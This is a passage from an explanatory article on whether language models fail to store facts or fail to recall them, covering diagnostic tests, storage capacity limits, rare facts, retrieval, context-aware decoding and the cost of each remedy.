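Calderon and colleagues use versions of the first four. The fifth tests whether the model can use a fact it has been given.

| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plainly, right with thinking | Recall failure | Thinking, or training that improves direct recall |
| Right only after the cut-off text | Recall failure | Prompts with more context, or further tuning |
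| Right only as multiple choice | Unclear: weak recall or partial knowledge | The cut-off text, before choosing a remedy |
| Right only with the document | Probably a storage failure | Retrieval, or more pretraining |
| Wrong even with the document | Failure to read or accept it | A check of the document, then context-aware decoding or a stronger model |

A stored fact can look missing if the model declines to answer a plain question, and a lucky guess can look like recall. Letting the model think first can also mislead, because it may then infer the answer or guess more readily.

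Multiple choice is the easiest test to pass without knowing the fact. If passing a four-option question means getting more than half of eight attempts right, a model that makes a new guess each time would pass about 3% of questions, but one that repeats the same guess would pass 25%. Calderon and colleagues put the correct option in each position twice, so a model can't pass by always choosing the same letter, though it can still rule out implausible options.

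The cut-off text can give the answer away. The museum could check for this with documents newer than the model. The test can also miss stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found that in fewer than 0.5% of cases, models directly recalled a fact that had failed the storage test. The test therefore seems to miss few facts that are easy to recall, but it may miss more of those that are harder to recall, which matter most for this diagnosis.

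Success with the full document shows only that the model can read it. Failure is more informative, provided the document is correct.

These tests are more reliable for a set of questions than for a single one. With 200 questions, an estimate that 30% of errors are storage failures has a margin of error of about 6 points. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of tests at about $500 for a leading model and 2,150 facts, so testing 200 facts would cost roughly $50.

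### How much can a model store?

*MLPs are Hebbians* gives a simple proof that storage has a limit. A model with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If each of F unrelated facts can take any of V values, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and the model needs a different setting for each. Therefore:

W ≥ F log₂ V / b

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that this limit holds however the weights are arranged, but trained models store much less than it allows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random sequences, which can only be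 memorized, so their figure is less relevant to facts that appear in varied sentences.

The table shows how much the training conditions matter by applying Allen-Zhu and Li's results to a model with 1 billion parameters. Each invented person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers add up to 47.6 bits per person, the figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also uses. The table ignores the capacity needed to store names.

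| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances of each fact | 2 | 42 million |
| The same, with weights later compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million |
| 100 appearances | 1 | 21 million |
| 100 appearances, with seven junk tokens for every useful one | 0.05 | 1 million |
| The same, with a marker before each useful text | 0.5 | 11 million |

In this setting, junk text in the training data reduces the amount of knowledge the model stores 20-fold, even though each fact still appears 100 times. Labeling each text with a marker, such as its website's name, recovers much of the loss, apparently because the model learns which texts are rich in facts.

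*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that this effect can have a sharp threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training mix, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. It began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, which reduces overall error more when used to learn patterns in the rest of the text. Larger models had lower thresholds.

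Adding factual text can therefore fail to help. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) found that when the training data contains more facts than a model can hold, the model stores fewer than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare. The paper proposes removing some of the training data. Gu and colleagues likewise got models to memorise more biographies, either by dropping some so that the rest appeared more often or by rewriting the biographies more compactly.

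### Why rare facts are harder

Researchers already knew in 2023 that frequency mattered. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant entity, and Mallen and colleagues found that models were reliable only about popular entities and needed retrieval for the rest. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between frequency and recall appears early in training and strengthens over time.

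Smith and colleagues combine frequency with model size. In their tests of scholarly references, they model the quality of recall as

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The two factors explain 60% of the variation across 16 models. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold larger Llama model scores about 0.22 higher, while a topic with ten times as many publications scores about 0.08 higher. At those rates, a model would have to be about 2.3 times as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the publications.

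Better training methods may not reduce the model size needed to store obscure facts. Li compared 100 open models released at different times and found no detectable improvement over time in obscure factual knowledge among models of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, compared with the 1.3 points predicted from the trend in general capabilities. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

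Li's hardest questions are about much more obscure subjects than WikiProfile's, which helps explain why Calderon and colleagues found far higher storage rates. Li also asks only plain questions, so some of the errors could be failures to recall facts the model had stored.

### What retrieval adds

A typical retrieval system splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into a vector, then puts the few passages with the closest vectors in the prompt. The documents can be newer than the model, private, or about subjects too rare for the model to have stored.

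In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) gave a tuned Llama 3.1 8B model retrieved passages from web text, Wikipedia and other common training sources. Its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 1.5% to 65.7%, and to 74.0% when a second model reordered the passages. The contrastive and steering methods described earlier changed recall scores by only a few points in most tests.

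Retrieval can help even with documents the model has already trained on. Fang and colleagues pretrained models on a set of documents and then let them search the same set. Across five training budgets, a model without retrieval would have needed an average of 4.9 times as much training to match the MMLU score of a model with retrieval, and 2.9 times as much at the largest budget. The models without retrieval had therefore either failed to store the useful information or failed to recall it. Retrieval fixes both, so the gain doesn't show which failure was more common.

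In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, varying how much text went into pretraining and how much into a searchable store. Below about five training tokens per parameter, an extra token helped more in pretraining than in the store. Above that, one token in the store could replace several in pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per parameter. But the total benefit of retrieval can still be small when a model is already well trained, and the comparison equalises the amount of text without accounting for differences in computation.

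Singh and colleagues also found that a retrieval store with one token per parameter usually gave about 91% of the largest gain they measured. This probably doesn't apply to rare facts, because most of their tests were multiple-choice exams and a random sample of a few billion tokens is unlikely to include the one page about an obscure painter.

A larger document collection can also compensate for a smaller model. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with up to 12 blocks of about 22 million web documents each. On Natural Questions, the 1.7B model answered 29.9% of questions exactly right with four blocks, while the 4B model answered 28.5% with one. On TriviaQA, the 1.7B model needed seven blocks to catch up with the 4B model's one-block score.

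### How retrieval fails

If the search misses the right passage, the model must rely on its own weights. Ning and colleagues found that larger collections helped mainly because the retrieved passages contained the answer more often, while how well the models used those passages barely changed. Most of the benefit came from the first block of the collection, which let the models answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had missed without retrieval. The second block added only 3% to 4%.

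Search can also become less accurate as documents are added, especially when many of them are similar. *FormBench* (2026) tested searches of chemical formulation patents with 23,000 to 749,000 irrelevant passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, one commercial system's ranking score fell from 0.34 to 0.06 as the collection grew. The score of a Qwen3 model trained for this type of search fell less, from 0.75 to 0.51.

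Retrieval is particularly unreliable for numbers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval was perfect on distinctive facts but failed badly on facts that differed only in a value, because their vectors were almost identical. The paper's system instead stores each fact under its subject and property and looks it up exactly. This works well for a museum's catalogue but less well for facts in ordinary prose.

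Finally, a model can receive the right passage and not use it. Fang and colleagues found that adding retrieval changed 28% of one model's MMLU answers, while switching to a model twice as large changed 40%. They suggest that when retrieval didn't help, the model was usually ignoring the passages rather than being misled by them. One reason may be that the model already had a strong stored belief about the answer.

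### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding is a decoding fix for a model that ignores its documents. It runs the same model with and without the document and contrasts the two sets of logits:

z(v) = (1 + β) z_with(v) − β z_without(v)

This is the earlier contrastive rule, using the model without the document as the weaker side. Suppose a museum has replaced its director, Adams, with Baker. The model learned in pretraining that Adams was the director, but the document names Baker. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.5.

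| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Score before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | .70 | .50 | .42 |
| Baker (correct) | .02 | .40 | 1.79 |

The document makes Baker 20 times as likely, but Adams is still more likely, so greedy decoding would give the outdated name. The contrast amplifies the change and puts Baker first. The new fact comes from the document, and decoding only increases its influence.

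Context-aware decoding would amplify a false document in the same way. It can also turn a passing mention into an answer, just as contrast put Lyon ahead of Paris in the earlier example. It therefore works best when the document is trustworthy and the model's stored information is probably out of date.

### Decoding with an external memory

Some methods add facts to the next-token probabilities without putting a document in the prompt. A nearest-neighbour language model keeps a large store of contexts from a set of texts, each with the token that came next. When the model writes, it finds the stored contexts whose activations are most similar to its current ones. Each match votes for its next token, and closer matches count for more. The method then mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

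p(v) = (1 − λ) p_model(v) + λ p_store(v)

Unlike contrastive decoding, mixing a retrieval store's probabilities with the model's can promote a token to which the model gives almost no probability. Suppose the store gives a painter's correct birthday a probability of .90 and the model gives it almost none. If the store's weight, λ, is 0.3, the correct date gets .27. That is enough to rank it first if the model spreads its probability evenly over the other dates. If the model instead gives one wrong date .60, that date keeps .42, and the correct date ranks first only if λ is above 0.4.

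Searching the store for every token is slow. *Memory Decoder* (2025) therefore trains a small model to imitate the store's predictions and mixes the small model's output with the main model's in the same way. In a test with a 1.5B Qwen model and a 0.5B memory, answering took 1.28 times as long as with the main model alone, compared with 1.51 times for putting retrieved text in the prompt and 2.17 times for nearest-neighbour search.

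In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained memories with up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Adding the largest memory to Pythia-410M raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3. The combined model scored about the same as Pythia-12B with 39% fewer parameters. But the memory started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, and if that copy was fully trained, the memory received slightly more training computation in total than Pythia-12B.

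The nearest-neighbour model imports facts from a store of text, while Memory Decoder imports them from the weights of another model, much as a tuned small model can bring in recent news. Specialised memories can help, but the gain varies by subject. They added 18 points to Qwen3-14B's score on a set of biology tests, 9 on law and 3 on finance.

### How storage limits a recall fix

Suppose we need 1,000 facts. Model A stores 77% of them and Model B stores 97%, which is close to what Calderon and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Pro. When asked directly, A states 360 and B states 720. The table assumes that retrieval finds the right document 90% of the time and that the models then answer correctly 95% of the time. When retrieval misses, the table assumes they do as well as they would without it.

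| Method | A: correct | B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 360 | 720 |
| A fix that recovers half of the unstated stored facts | 565 | 845 |
| A perfect recall fix | 770 | 970 |
| Retrieval | 891 | 927 |

Even a perfect recall fix can't bring A above 770, except through inference or lucky guesses, so retrieval is better for A. For B, a perfect recall fix would beat retrieval, but no known method comes close to perfect recall. Even the fix that recovers half is optimistic for A, since thinking recovered only about a fifth of Gemma 3 27B's unstated facts.

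The retrieval figures are probably somewhat optimistic too. A search is more likely to miss documents about obscure subjects, which are also the subjects the models recall least about.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost in advance | Extra cost per answer | Source of any new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, smaller model | Low if a suitable one exists | About 2% for a 1.5B model beside a 65B one, or 20% for two 7B models beside a 70B one | The second model |
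| Long thinking | None if the model can already think | Often hundreds of tokens for a one-line answer | None, apart from inference |
| Search | Building and updating an index | Often a few thousand tokens to read, plus waiting time | The documents |
| More pretraining | Very high | None at the same size, more for a larger model | The training text |

The percentages assume that computation grows in proportion to model size. They ignore the extra memory that a second model needs.

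Most of the computation that retrieval adds comes from reading the retrieved text, since the search takes very little. Ning and colleagues estimate about 7 million arithmetic operations to search one block of documents and 1.7 trillion for their smallest model to generate an answer. The second figure assumes a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, most of which is retrieved text. A plain question might need fewer than 100 tokens.

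Waiting time can matter more to users. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares three configurations on 50,000 documents. The fastest answered 95% of queries in under 0.3 seconds, but its searches were much less accurate. The other two took about 7 and 18 seconds, and the slower one was more faithful to the documents, scoring 0.93 against 0.79.

Whether extra training or retrieval takes less computation depends on how many questions the model answers. Fang and colleagues' largest model would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ more training operations to match retrieval's MMLU score. If that model had 50 billion parameters, reading 2,000 retrieved tokens per question would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The extra training would then take less computation than retrieval only after about 7 billion questions, a number that a very popular service might reach but a museum would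 not. Training would also have to be repeated to keep the facts up to date.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but Li found that their total number of weights predicts factual knowledge better than the number used per token. Developers can therefore build models that store more facts without a proportional increase in the computation for each answer.

### The cases for better recall and for external knowledge

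Calderon and colleagues argue that improvements are now likely to come from better use of what models store. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their benchmark, and even with thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts. They also argue that models need facts in their weights to respond quickly, write fluently and connect ideas across subjects. A search can supply a fact only if something prompts the system to look for it. In the earlier test on pairs of scientists, for example, the researchers chose which profiles to supply.

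One argument for external knowledge is that a model can store only so much. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Documents are also easier to update than weights, and users can check them. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers divide their text into material for the model to learn and material for it to look up.

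However, external knowledge has to be accurate. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) points out that retrieval moves the difficulty from memory to search and verification. Wang and colleagues report that RETRO, a model pretrained with retrieval, made fewer errors than a comparable GPT model but needed about 25% more training computation. They also note that errors in its database could reach its answers.

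Much of the disagreement depends on which facts people ask about. Calderon and colleagues' argument is strongest for subjects with a Wikipedia page, and Li's is strongest for people and institutions that few documents mention. Museum visitors, for example, will ask about both, and about this week's opening hours, which no pretrained model could have stored.

A system could answer the easy questions directly, think about harder ones and search for the rest. Leading models needed thinking for only 10% to 20% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, so this approach could save a lot of computation if the system can detect when its direct answer is likely to be wrong.
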